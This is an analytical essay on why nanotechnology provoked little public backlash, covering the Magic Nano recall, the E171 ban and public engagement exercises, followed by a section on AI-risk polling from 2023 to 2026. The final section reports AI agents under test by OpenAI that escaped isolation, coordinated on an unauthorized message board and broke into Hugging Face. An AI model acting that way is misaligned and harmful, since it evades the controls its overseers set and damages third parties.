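The label raised the risk rating by about half a point, roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. Reassurance about skin did not lower it, and describing the benefits had no statistically significant effect. People may have assumed that nobody would require a label on a harmless ingredient. Siegrist and Keller point out that avoiding the product might not make anyone safer, because some older sunscreen chemicals may interfere with hormones.

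This result need not conflict with the fall in opposition after Vermont labelled GM food, because the two studies measured different things. The Swiss respondents saw an unfamiliar label on an unfamiliar product once, while Vermont's shoppers saw labels on food they already bought. The EU has required the word "nano" in brackets in cosmetics ingredient lists since 2013, which is far less conspicuous than the label in the experiment.

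### The Magic Nano recall

In March 2006 a German discount chain sold two aerosol sprays for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces, Magic-Nano-Glasversiegeler and Magic-Nano-Keramikversiegeler, as a special offer. On 27 March a poison centre in Erfurt received the first report of a person with breathing trouble. The number of cases reached 69 two days later and eventually rose to 150. Most people had a violent cough after using the spray in a small bathroom, and eight had fluid in the lungs.

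The distributor began a recall within a day of the authorities' intervention, but finding the cause took much longer. *Cases of poisoning reported by physicians 2006*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), records that the distributor did not know what was in its own products and that the suppliers claimed trade secrecy. On 12 April, BfR's *Cause of intoxications with nano spray not yet fully elucidated* (2006) still described the products as "novel sealing sprays with nano particles".

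In *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006), ETC Group renewed its 2003 call for a moratorium. The group acknowledged that nobody knew whether nanotechnology was to blame, and argued that this lack of knowledge was the problem, because no government required separate safety checks for the nano form of an approved substance.

On 26 May the institute announced that the sprays contained no nanoparticles (BfR, *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems triggered by sealing*, 2006). The word "nano" referred to the thin film the spray left behind. The fine aerosol droplets probably caused the illnesses, because they could reach the deepest parts of the lungs. The same liquid had been on sale for years in pump bottles, which produce larger droplets, without any reports of illness. Ordinary waterproofing sprays had caused similar outbreaks in the 1980s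 and in 2002.

For eight weeks, people had reason to think that nanotechnology had poisoned more than 100 consumers. The event had many of the features that amplify fear according to the social amplification framework: an invisible agent, puzzled experts, secretive companies and a campaign group ready to interpret it. Yet Friedman and Egolf found only six articles about it in their American and British sources. German readers probably saw more, but BfR's *Risikowahrnehmung beim Thema Nanotechnologie*, which counted 1,696 articles on nanotechnology in nine German publications from 2000 to 2007, found that coverage peaked in 2004 and then declined.

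The institute's finding came at the end of May, so it cannot explain the small reaction in the first weeks. The quick recall probably helped, since shops could remove the two sprays within days, which removed the danger. StarLink maize had led to a much larger recall, even though no illness was proven, because it had spread through the food supply. The Magic Nano story also did not resonate, because few people had an existing worry about nanotechnology for it to confirm.

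A more serious incident received even less attention. In August 2009 scientists reported that seven workers had fallen severely ill at a Chinese factory where they used a paint containing nanoparticles, and that two of them had died. Critics pointed to bad ventilation and other chemicals as possible causes. None of the American newspapers in Friedman and Egolf's study mentioned the case.

### Testing the explanations

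The most common explanation is that nanotechnology never had a major risk event. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, similarly argue that people saw little risk because they had no vivid and frightening images of what could go wrong. This is partly true, since nothing comparable to BSE or Three Mile Island occurred. But an event becomes major partly because newspapers, politicians and campaigners draw attention to it. Hardly anyone did so after the alarming events involving Magic Nano and the Chinese factory, so part of what needs explaining is why neither became a sustained event.

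Expected benefits are a more plausible explanation. Opponents of GM food mostly saw no use for it, while people generally expected nanotechnology to bring better medicine, materials and computers. Some products had visible benefits, such as sunscreen that left no white film. However, many people could not have named a nanotechnology product. Their optimism seems to have come from a general belief that new technology improves life, as Pidgeon and colleagues found in American and British workshops.

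Food is a useful test because it changes the application but not the technology. Besley describes a Swiss study in which people found food with added health benefits less attractive than ordinary food if nanotechnology had supplied the benefits. Other surveys also found more concern about nanotechnology in food than in most other uses. So GM crops probably met more opposition than nanotechnology partly because people eat them. Food companies seldom advertised nanotechnology, and wary shoppers had little to refuse.

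Nanotechnology was also too diverse to oppose as a whole. The Royal Society preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because the word covers so many materials and uses. Jaspers doubts that differences between the technologies explain much, and argues that nanotechnology's developers, which included arms, chemical and drug companies, were as easy to caricature as Monsanto. But opponents of GM crops could boycott one ingredient made by a few companies, and supermarkets could replace it, whereas a boycott of nanotechnology would have had to cover products as different as computer chips, tennis rackets, sunscreen and cancer drugs.

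The law also made nanomaterials harder to block. Most entered the market under existing laws on chemicals and consumer goods, so European governments could not stop them by withholding votes, as they had with GM crops. Opponents had to win new restrictions instead.

Many campaign groups, including Greenpeace and the American group Environmental Defense Fund, stayed in discussions with industry and regulators. But Britain's Soil Association announced a ban on nanoparticles in the organic products it certifies, and Friends of the Earth called for a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. In 2009 and 2010 French protesters who called nanotechnology "totalitarian" stopped several public debates.

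Violent opposition to nanotechnology did not win mass support either. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a university near Mexico City. A small anti-technology group claimed responsibility and cited nanotechnology, and even grey goo, among its reasons.

Jaspers writes that the groups held back partly for practical reasons: they were busy with GM crops and a huge reform of EU chemicals law, and Green members of the European Parliament were already pressing for nanotechnology rules. The Commission also paid for dialogues and for training campaigners, spending almost €19 million on ethical, legal and social projects between 2001 and 2012. That was about 0.4 percent of what the EU planned to spend on nanotechnology research over roughly the same years. Jaspers could not tell whether the funding gave campaigners any lasting influence.

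### Did early rule-making keep Europe calm?

Jaspers gives the EU most of the credit for avoiding a backlash. By the early 2000s the EU had new scientific committees and was already rewriting its laws on chemicals, cosmetics and food, so it could add clauses on nanomaterials without passing a separate "nano law". Officials had learned from the GM dispute to act before national governments did. Industry wanted legal certainty and public trust, while the Commission wanted a return on its investment. In 2004 the Commission promised "timely" regulation, and for several years it mainly paid for research into the risks.

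The documents support this account of what officials were trying to do, but it is weaker as an explanation of public calm. The first major EU law with specific rules for nanomaterials, on cosmetics, dates from 2009 and did not fully apply until 2013, yet there had been little concern in surveys or newspapers throughout the decade. Promises might have reassured campaigners and companies during those years, but they can hardly have reassured people who had never heard of nanotechnology.

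The American public was just as quiet, although the United States passed fewer specific rules, so European rule-making was probably not necessary for calm. The rules could still have had an effect in Europe, because Americans had also reacted less to GM crops and may have needed less reassurance. Jaspers acknowledges that learning by officials is hard to prove.

The timing largely rules out EU law as the cause of the early calm. The studies of food show that the application matters, and the events of 2006 and 2009 show that harm alone does not start a scare. The evidence cannot separate the effects of low awareness, thin coverage and restrained campaigning, because each reinforced the others. Editors saw little public interest, campaigners saw few potential supporters, and the public heard little from either. It is just as hard to tell how much the range of products mattered compared with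 people's hopes for them, since both were present from the start.

### Why researchers called it an attenuated hazard

Pidgeon and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nanotechnology "may at present be an attenuated hazard". They drew on interviews by Susanna Priest and colleagues in South Carolina, which suggested that people had barely thought about its risks. Meanwhile, scientists had unanswered questions that they considered serious. In 2008, for instance, Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation like that from asbestos. The study led to seven articles in the sources Friedman and Egolf examined.

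The comparison with radon is imperfect because experts can estimate how many people radon kills, but they mostly lacked the data to do the same for nanomaterials. The danger also varies with the material, its shape and how people are exposed to it. Long nanotubes in factory air are a plausible hazard, while those embedded in a tennis racket may not harm players. The term "attenuated" therefore fits particular materials better than nanotechnology as a whole, and the phrase "may at present be" was suitably cautious.

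Pidgeon and colleagues also saw that asking people about the risks of something they had never considered might create the concern that researchers in their own field wanted to measure.

### What the quiet cost

The rules came slowly. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register substances that they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. That threshold suits bulk chemicals better than materials that may be potent in tiny amounts. While the law was going through the European Parliament in 2006, Green members tried to have all nanomaterials treated as substances of very high concern, and failed. The EU changed REACH only in 2018:

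| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Royal Society recommends treating nanoparticles as new chemicals |
| 2009 | The EU adopts labelling and notification rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics |
| 2011 | The European Commission recommends a general definition of "nanomaterial" |
| 2013 | The cosmetics rules take full effect |
| 2018 | The EU amends REACH to require specific safety data on nano forms |
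| 2020 | The REACH amendment takes effect |

More than 15 years passed between the Royal Society's recommendation and the REACH requirement, whereas the EU rewrote its GM laws within about four years of the 1999 scare. Public pressure might have made officials hurry, but much of the delay was technical. Laboratories lacked reliable tests, and in 2010 an EU scientific committee was still discussing, in a 46-page document, how to define a nanomaterial. A public scare would not have solved these problems, though it might have brought more money for safety research or stopped some sales in the meantime.

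The lack of public controversy also had a downside for democracy. Jaspers, who generally admires the EU's approach, notes that it moved decisions from open politics into technical procedures that outsiders could hardly follow.

Titanium dioxide shows how long an exposure can go unnoticed. Food companies have used it for decades as a white colouring, called E171 in Europe, in sweets, chewing gum and icing. Up to half of its particles are nano-sized, but few shoppers knew this. In 2017 French researchers reported that it had caused early precancerous changes in the colons of some rats. Campaigners took up the issue, and France suspended its use in food from January 2020.

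The European Food Safety Authority found no clear cause for concern about E171 in 2016. In May 2021, with more data on the smallest particles, it concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. It did not find that E171 had harmed anyone who ate it. The EU withdrew approval in January 2022, and manufacturers had to stop using it in food that August. The EU still allowed it in medicines because a sudden ban could have caused shortages. British and Canadian authorities examined the evidence and did not withdraw approval, and a United Nations expert committee reaffirmed in 2023 that the additive was safe at the levels people eat.

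A separate court case has caused some confusion about the ban. The EU had classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The EU's General Court annulled that classification in November 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The case concerned inhaled powder, so the food ban stayed in force.

The ban does not prove that the years of inattention harmed consumers. If the additive is harmless, they lost nothing before 2022, and food makers have since replaced it needlessly. If it damages DNA, people were exposed to that risk for 18 years after the Royal Society asked for safety assessments of nanoparticles in consumer products. The EU acted after a campaign and a national ban in France, much as it had with GM crops.

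## What early public engagement on nanotechnology achieved

By the time of GM Nation?, opinions had hardened and a GM maize was nearly ready to plant. British officials and researchers wanted to discuss nanotechnology with the public at a much earlier stage. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for a debate "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". Over the next six years, universities, research councils, campaigners and governments tried this early discussion, known as upstream engagement, in Europe and North America.

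They did not all want the same thing from it. Boholm and Larsson (2019), in *What is the problem?*, reviewed 62 papers on communicating nanotechnology to the public and set out three common arguments for dialogue. Each needs its own test of success:

| Argument | Purpose of engagement | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | To win trust and prevent controversy | Less conflict than there would have been without it |
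| Substantive | To make better decisions | A decision that improved because of what people said |
| Normative | To give people a say as a democratic right | People could take part on fair terms, and decision-makers answered them |

These aims can conflict. If a citizens' panel persuades a ministry to withdraw a dangerous face cream, it has improved the decision, even if the withdrawal frightens customers and adds to the controversy. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) also counts securing acceptance and managing blame among the instrumental aims.

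The British government mixed all three. In its 2004 science strategy, it hoped early debate would keep public scepticism from holding technologies back, and it later called dialogue "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". But it also promised to help institutions respond to people's concerns and to show how those concerns had affected regulation.

### A jury in Halifax and a panel in east London

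NanoJury UK met in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in the summer of 2005. Jasber Singh, a researcher on the project, traces the idea to Doug Parr of Greenpeace UK and Mark Welland of Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), the final report of the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, describes how the jury worked. The government funded the group to learn from the British public engagement exercises.

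The organizers found 16 local residents through the electoral register and through youth and community workers, because they wanted people whom science policy seldom reaches. The jurors spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they chose themselves. They then spent ten on nanotechnology and questioned six witnesses. openDemocracy quotes one juror, a taxi driver, as saying that the word "nano" had meant nothing to them at first.

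The jurors agreed unanimously that public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment. They also wanted all manufactured nanoparticles labelled in plain English and tested as new substances. None of their unanimous recommendations called for a moratorium. A government group on nanotechnology promised a reply but had not sent one two years later. The later European rules on testing are poor evidence of the jury's influence, because the Royal Society had asked for much the same thing a year before the jury met.

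The Nanodialogues were four experiments that the think tank Demos and Lancaster University ran with outside partners, at a cost of £210,000. In the first experiment, 13 east London residents attended three workshops in early 2006 on using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They concluded that nobody should use nanoparticles this way until more was known about the long-term effects.

The Environment Agency, a partner in the experiment, was the only institution to have formally replied to any of the British exercises by mid-2007. It wrote that the residents' conversations closely matched those among British scientists. This is good evidence that people with no scientific background could handle the subject, but it also suggests that the agency learned little that its own experts could not have told it.

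The other three experiments covered different decisions. Participants in a dialogue with two research councils supported basic research but doubted that anyone held its funders properly to account. In Zimbabwe, members of two communities joined policymakers for three days to discuss whether nanotechnology could help provide clean water. They asked for affordable equipment that local people could maintain. The consumer goods company Unilever worked with Demos on focus groups about hair products, oral care and food.

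### How opinions changed with discussion

Demos and Lancaster had already run a separate project in 2005, in which five focus groups in London and Manchester each met twice. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) reports that participants typically knew nothing about nanotechnology at first and were surprised by how much money governments and companies were spending on it. They grew enthusiastic about the medical uses, then uneasy about unforeseen problems, and finally pessimistic about whether anyone could control the technology for the common good. One mother who had liked the sound of a nanotechnology face cream said a week later that she "wouldn't touch it now with a barge pole".

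The organizers had shown every group three visions of the future, including a sceptical one based partly on the ETC Group's warnings, so the growing unease partly reflects what participants were given to discuss. But participants did not simply adopt the sceptical vision. They worried mainly that powerful companies and governments would control the technology and keep the public uninformed.

Optimism lasted longer in the parallel American and British workshops that Nick Pidgeon, Barbara Harthorn and colleagues reported in 2009. Small groups in Santa Barbara and Cardiff discussed either energy or health uses of nanotechnology in the same format. Pidgeon and colleagues report that people in both countries talked more about the social side of nanotechnology's risks than the technical side. The workshops were a research project and weren't tied to a policy decision, so they mainly showed how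 people reason about an unfamiliar technology.

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 was a larger American experiment, with 74 people at six sites. They considered how nanotechnology might combine with biotechnology, computing and brain science to enhance human abilities. Each group met in person for a weekend at the start and another at the end. In between, all the groups met together online and questioned experts.

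The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would outweigh the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. The groups wanted better regulation and public information, and thought that treating disease should come before enhancing healthy people. A 2003 law had required the national nanotechnology programme to hold public discussions, such as citizens' panels. But the forum was a university project, and no agency had committed to acting on its reports.

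*Nanotechnologies and upstream public engagement* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2012) reviewed 18 public engagement projects in Europe and North America. In several, participants were clearly positive about nanotechnology. In one early American study, most still thought the benefits outweighed the risks after several hours of discussion. In other projects, participants remained ambivalent even as they learned more, and doubted whether government and industry would act in the public interest.

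Recruitment may explain some of the variation. Small Talk, a British programme of 20 events with more than 1,200 participants, found more support for nanotechnology than the other British projects did. Many participants were enthusiasts who regularly attended science lectures, and some had paid for a ticket. Self-selection had also shaped the audience of GM Nation?, by attracting opponents of GM crops.

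### The healthcare dialogue and the funding call

One exercise was tied to a decision from the start. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council needed to narrow down a large research programme it was planning on nanotechnology in medicine. The council had already taken part in the Nanodialogues, and its advisory panel on societal issues urged it to consult the public as well as experts.

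The council held two workshops in each of four cities: London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Twenty-two people attended each workshop, so about 88 took part if everyone came back for the second. They compared six possible uses of nanotechnology, which the council had drawn up after consulting academics, doctors and companies:

| Use | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease early | Strong support, because people could act on the information |
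| Delivering drugs to their target with fewer side effects | Strong support |
| Devices that diagnose a condition and release the treatment themselves | Some disquiet, because they might take control away from patients |
| Surfaces that kill germs | Lower priority |
| Materials that help tissue regenerate | Lower priority |
| Developing new drugs | Lower priority |

The council's expert advisers then recommended a funding call for the two most popular uses. The physicist Richard Jones writes in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* that the dialogue had a significant impact on this choice. Jones advised the research councils and chaired the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, so his account is an insider's. The experts might have chosen the same two uses anyway. Even so, this is the clearest case of influence among these exercises. The council had a decision to make and a short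 list of options, its staff attended the dialogue, and it could act on the results itself.

Most of the other exercises had none of these advantages. The Office of Science and Innovation was the main funder of the British work, but many of the recommendations were for the environment department, which had not helped plan the projects. Some officials had expected a measure of public opinion and did not know what to do with the views of 16 people.

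Gavelin and colleagues found it very hard to connect the public's concerns with any change in regulation, and saw no evidence that the projects had increased public confidence, even among participants. They argued that judging the projects by whether officials adopted the recommendations was too narrow, because taking part could also change people. Six of the eight scientists they interviewed said taking part had made them think about the wider effects of their work. A woman had asked one of them whether to use a sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and the scientists could not answer. The scientist she asked later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

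That is a real effect, and counting adopted recommendations would miss it. But the interviewees were volunteers, and Gavelin and Wilson worked for Involve, a public engagement organization. It is also hard to see how an exercise could fail if any change in anyone's outlook counts as success.

### The French national debate

France held a much larger debate, with 17 public meetings planned around the country between October 2009 and February 2010. An August 2009 law required the debate, and the National Commission for Public Debate ran it. The commission is an independent body better known for debates on roads and power lines. The organizers matched some meetings to local industry, with cosmetics on the agenda in Orléans and textiles in Lille.

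Opposition was strongest in Grenoble, a centre of nanotechnology research where activists had campaigned since the early 2000s. A local group, Pièces et main d'œuvre, argued that taking part in the debate meant accepting nanotechnology, because the state had already decided to develop it and was holding the debate to make that decision look democratic. The timing gave this argument some force, since the government had announced a €70 million plan to turn nanotechnology research into products in May 2009, five months before the first meeting.

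Protesters shouted down speakers and stopped several meetings, so the organizers held some later sessions behind closed doors. *Democratic Experiments* (Laurent, 2017) describes one on "ethics and governance" in February 2010. To attend, Laurent had to register online, go to a Paris metro station and collect a map from a woman there. The map led to an unmarked grey door, where two men in dark suits checked identity papers. The debate took place in the basement, and a television crew filmed it to show that it existed.

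Laurent's discussion group had only a handful of members, including the commission's president, an agriculture ministry official and a representative of a consumer organization. The consumer representative wanted people to be told which products contained nanomaterials. The ministry official replied that there was "no nano in food", although the white colouring E171, which contains nano-sized particles, was then in common use.

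The debate failed the normative test because admitting people only by appointment did not give the public a fair chance to take part. Vivagora, an association that wanted more democratic control of technology and had initially supported the debate, criticized the closed sessions. But the protesters share the blame, because in the open meetings they also silenced people who wanted to question nanotechnology.

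The ministries published their formal response in early 2012, about two years after the debate ended. France had already taken a more important step in July 2010, when it passed a law requiring companies to declare nanomaterials. According to Laurent, it was the first country with such a rule. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year has had to report the quantity and uses.

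At most, the debate helped bring about the register by holding the government to an existing promise. The August 2009 law that ordered the debate had also set a target of introducing compulsory declarations within two years. The register falls short of what the consumer representative wanted, because the published figures do not show which brands contain nanomaterials. In 2020 the French agency that runs the register found that much of the information companies supplied about their materials was too incomplete or unreliable for assessing risk.

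### Did engagement prevent a backlash?

Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, writes that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement. The engagement is unlikely to have prevented an outcry directly, because it reached so few people. Small Talk, the jury, the east London panel, the healthcare dialogue and a Bristol event for 100 sixth-formers reached about 1,400 people in total. Most of the participants Gavelin and colleagues interviewed had talked about nanotechnology with friends, family or colleagues. Even if all 1,400 had told 20 others, the engagement would have reached fewer than 30,000 people, or about one Briton in 2,000.

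The press did not spread the message either. In Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, Jones laments the lack of coverage of the jury's verdict. Even the *Guardian*, the jury's media sponsor, lost interest after dropping its weekly science section. Jones suspected that a different verdict would have attracted much more attention. If so, a calm verdict could do little to reassure the country, because the press was less likely to report it.

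The timing doesn't fit well either. British newspapers were already losing interest in runaway nanotechnology before the jury met. Much of southern and eastern Europe held few exercises of this kind and had no national scare. France had both the largest official debate and the most radical protests. The protests had started years before the debate, but the debate gave the protesters a national audience.

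Companies' later behaviour is further evidence against a direct effect of public engagement. Hilary Sutcliffe, director of the think tank MATTER, reviewed 23 publications, mainly reports of government-sponsored dialogues on new technologies. Participants consistently wanted companies to be open about what they used. Yet companies said almost nothing about nanotechnology on their websites, although at least 350 products containing it were on sale in Europe. Some firms feared that the word itself would scare customers. Companies ignored one of the clearest messages from the dialogues, and no backlash followed. Their silence may even have helped keep people calm, since shoppers could not object to an ingredient they did not know about.

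Engagement more plausibly had an indirect effect. A controversy needs campaigners, scientists or officials to start it, and engagement reached some of them. Greenpeace, which had led protests against GM crops, co-sponsored the jury and heard ordinary people call for safety tests and useful research. Pidgeon and colleagues note that it was one of the groups that tried to stay involved in the debate. But Greenpeace helped to set up the jury, so it was already willing to talk, and nobody has shown that it would have campaigned for a ban without the jury.

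### Can engagement create the fear it looks for?

Pidgeon and colleagues recognized that engagement may instead create concern by asking people about risks they had never considered. Participants in both the 2005 focus groups and the 2008 American forum became more wary, which suggests that this can happen.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon conclude from NanoJury UK's balanced recommendations that scientists and businesses need not fear that engagement will bring out only negative views. The healthcare dialogue supports this conclusion, because its participants explicitly rejected an overly cautious approach.

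People can also be right to become more worried. The mothers in London learned, correctly, that companies were selling creams whose long-term effects nobody had established. If organizers present the evidence fairly, people's new concern may be more accurate than their earlier lack of it. The risk of bias is greater when organizers choose the materials alone, so NanoJury UK had one panel check the balance of the process and another check the science. These exercises were also too small to have amplified fear across a whole country.

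Joyce Tait made a broader criticism in *Upstream engagement and the governance of science* (2009). The paper was about synthetic biology, which designs new biological parts and organisms, but it drew on Europe's experience with GM crops. In an extract published by the Innogen Centre (2010), Tait warned that decisions will shift with public opinion as it reacts to the latest events and media campaigns. Tait proposed "rules for engagement", with standards for the evidence people bring and an expectation that they will try to accommodate other views. Tait also asked when it is right to let one group's values limit everyone else's choices.

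Opinions about a technology with few products are indeed unstable, because people have little to base them on. The French protests also show that a small, committed group can decide what others get to discuss. However, campaigners did not take over the groups in Halifax and east London, and participants in the healthcare dialogue chose between uses of nanotechnology without blocking any of them. Careful recruitment and a specific question seem to address much of Tait's concern.

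Corporate Watch criticised upstream engagement, which it saw as a way for those with economic and political power to monitor and manage people's views. It doubted that the results could meaningfully shape technology. The unanswered recommendations of 2005 support that doubt, though the funding call of 2008 is a modest counterexample. That call let people choose among uses of nanotechnology, but nobody asked them whether the money would do more good elsewhere in medicine.

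Stirling and colleagues think engagement should cover that kind of choice by comparing a new technology with other ways of solving the same problem. For contaminated land, this would mean comparing nanoparticles with older ways of cleaning soil, or with leaving the site alone. Their proposal also partly answers Tait's question about limiting other people's choices, because a research council that funds one option leaves less money for the rest, whether or not it consults anyone. It does not settle who should have the final say, and Jones notes the objection that, in a representative democracy, the science minister answers to Parliament, not to a small citizens' jury.

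## How alarm about AI rose between 2023 and 2026

Warnings about nanotechnology reached few people. Warnings about AI reached many more, partly because some of them came from the people building it.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organization, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the laboratories did not agree to a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

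Public concern jumped in 2023. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and many people were trying a chatbot for the first time, so neither survey can separate the effect of the letters from that of the product.

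### The fear of extinction faded and then returned

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out how few surveys have asked the same question about AI over many years. On extinction, the best American series comes from YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI will end the human race:

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
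|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 45% |

The first result, from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), is based on 20,810 answers collected less than two weeks after the first letter appeared. YouGov surveyed 1,989 people that November, and most of the later samples had about 1,100. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the 2024 low, YouGov (2025) reports the two figures for 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports the latest figure.

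Both the fall to 36 percent and the rise to 45 percent are too large to be sampling error. Other differences between the surveys may have had some effect. In 2026, for instance, the question followed a list of other possible harms, which may have made people more worried. Even so, Americans in the spring of 2026 were only about as worried about extinction as they had been just after the first letter. Most of the rise had happened by June 2025, so the incidents of 2026 cannot explain it.

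Pew's broader question shows no such dip. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. People seem to have worried less about extinction for a time while remaining uneasy about AI in general. In YouGov's surveys, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society then rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in spring 2026.

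### What the polls of 2026 can and cannot show

Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June 2026, before the events that dominated the autumn, and again found 52 percent more concerned than excited about AI. But among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned had risen from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent. The share of all adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years had also risen, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent.

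The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives stronger evidence about change, because 1,241 people answered the same questions twice, first in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 percent to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. But opposition to data centres in people's own areas rose by about 12 points over the same months.

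Then came September, when a safety researcher left Anthropic with a public warning and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. Several pollsters asked about AI that month. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report one by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month:

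| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September, more than 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, national poll of adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

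The gap between YouGov's 45 percent in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not show that fear of extinction had soared, because the questions were different. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked whether it "will cause" the end of the human race. Someone who thinks a catastrophe possible but very unlikely could easily be concerned about the first and not the second.

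A British survey suggests that wording strongly affects responses. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75 percent were. That is almost the same as Quinnipiac's result, which came from a different country but used similarly loose wording. YouGov conducted its survey months before the incidents of 2026.

The questions that pollsters did repeat give mixed results. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed from March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Researchers had predicted that opinion on nanotechnology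 would split in this way if the public came to know it well.

The size of the partisan split depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction.

British worry also seems to have grown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings in September 2026, and Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in general in its long-running survey of social trends. Some of the British worry is about work. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that one in three adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their job at risk.

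### Worried voters ranked other issues higher

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The second question is a harder test of concern because voters had to rank AI against issues such as the cost of living or healthcare, whereas it is easy to tell a pollster that AI might end humanity.

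A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and also named AI. Roughly one in thirteen of the people who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the one in seventeen among voters in general. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

Saying that these voters don't care may be unfair. Some may expect the danger to arrive long after the next election, and others may see no way to vote on it. A Minnesota truck driver who feared losing work to self-driving trucks told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In their poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they did not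 have to choose between AI and other problems.

The voters' poll came before the summer's events, and AI may have moved up the list since. In 2026 surveys, people still worried more about the more immediate harms. In YouGov's spring survey, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 percent about loss of privacy and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18 percent about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

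### A break-in and two resignations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined the attack. METR published these findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

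The break-in resembles the spread of waste beyond a hazardous-waste site, news of which Kasperson and colleagues listed in 1988 as carrying a strong signal. People may take such news to mean that those in charge have lost control. The break-in carries a strong signal because the barriers around the agents failed, and people will ask what more capable agents might do.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according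 to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

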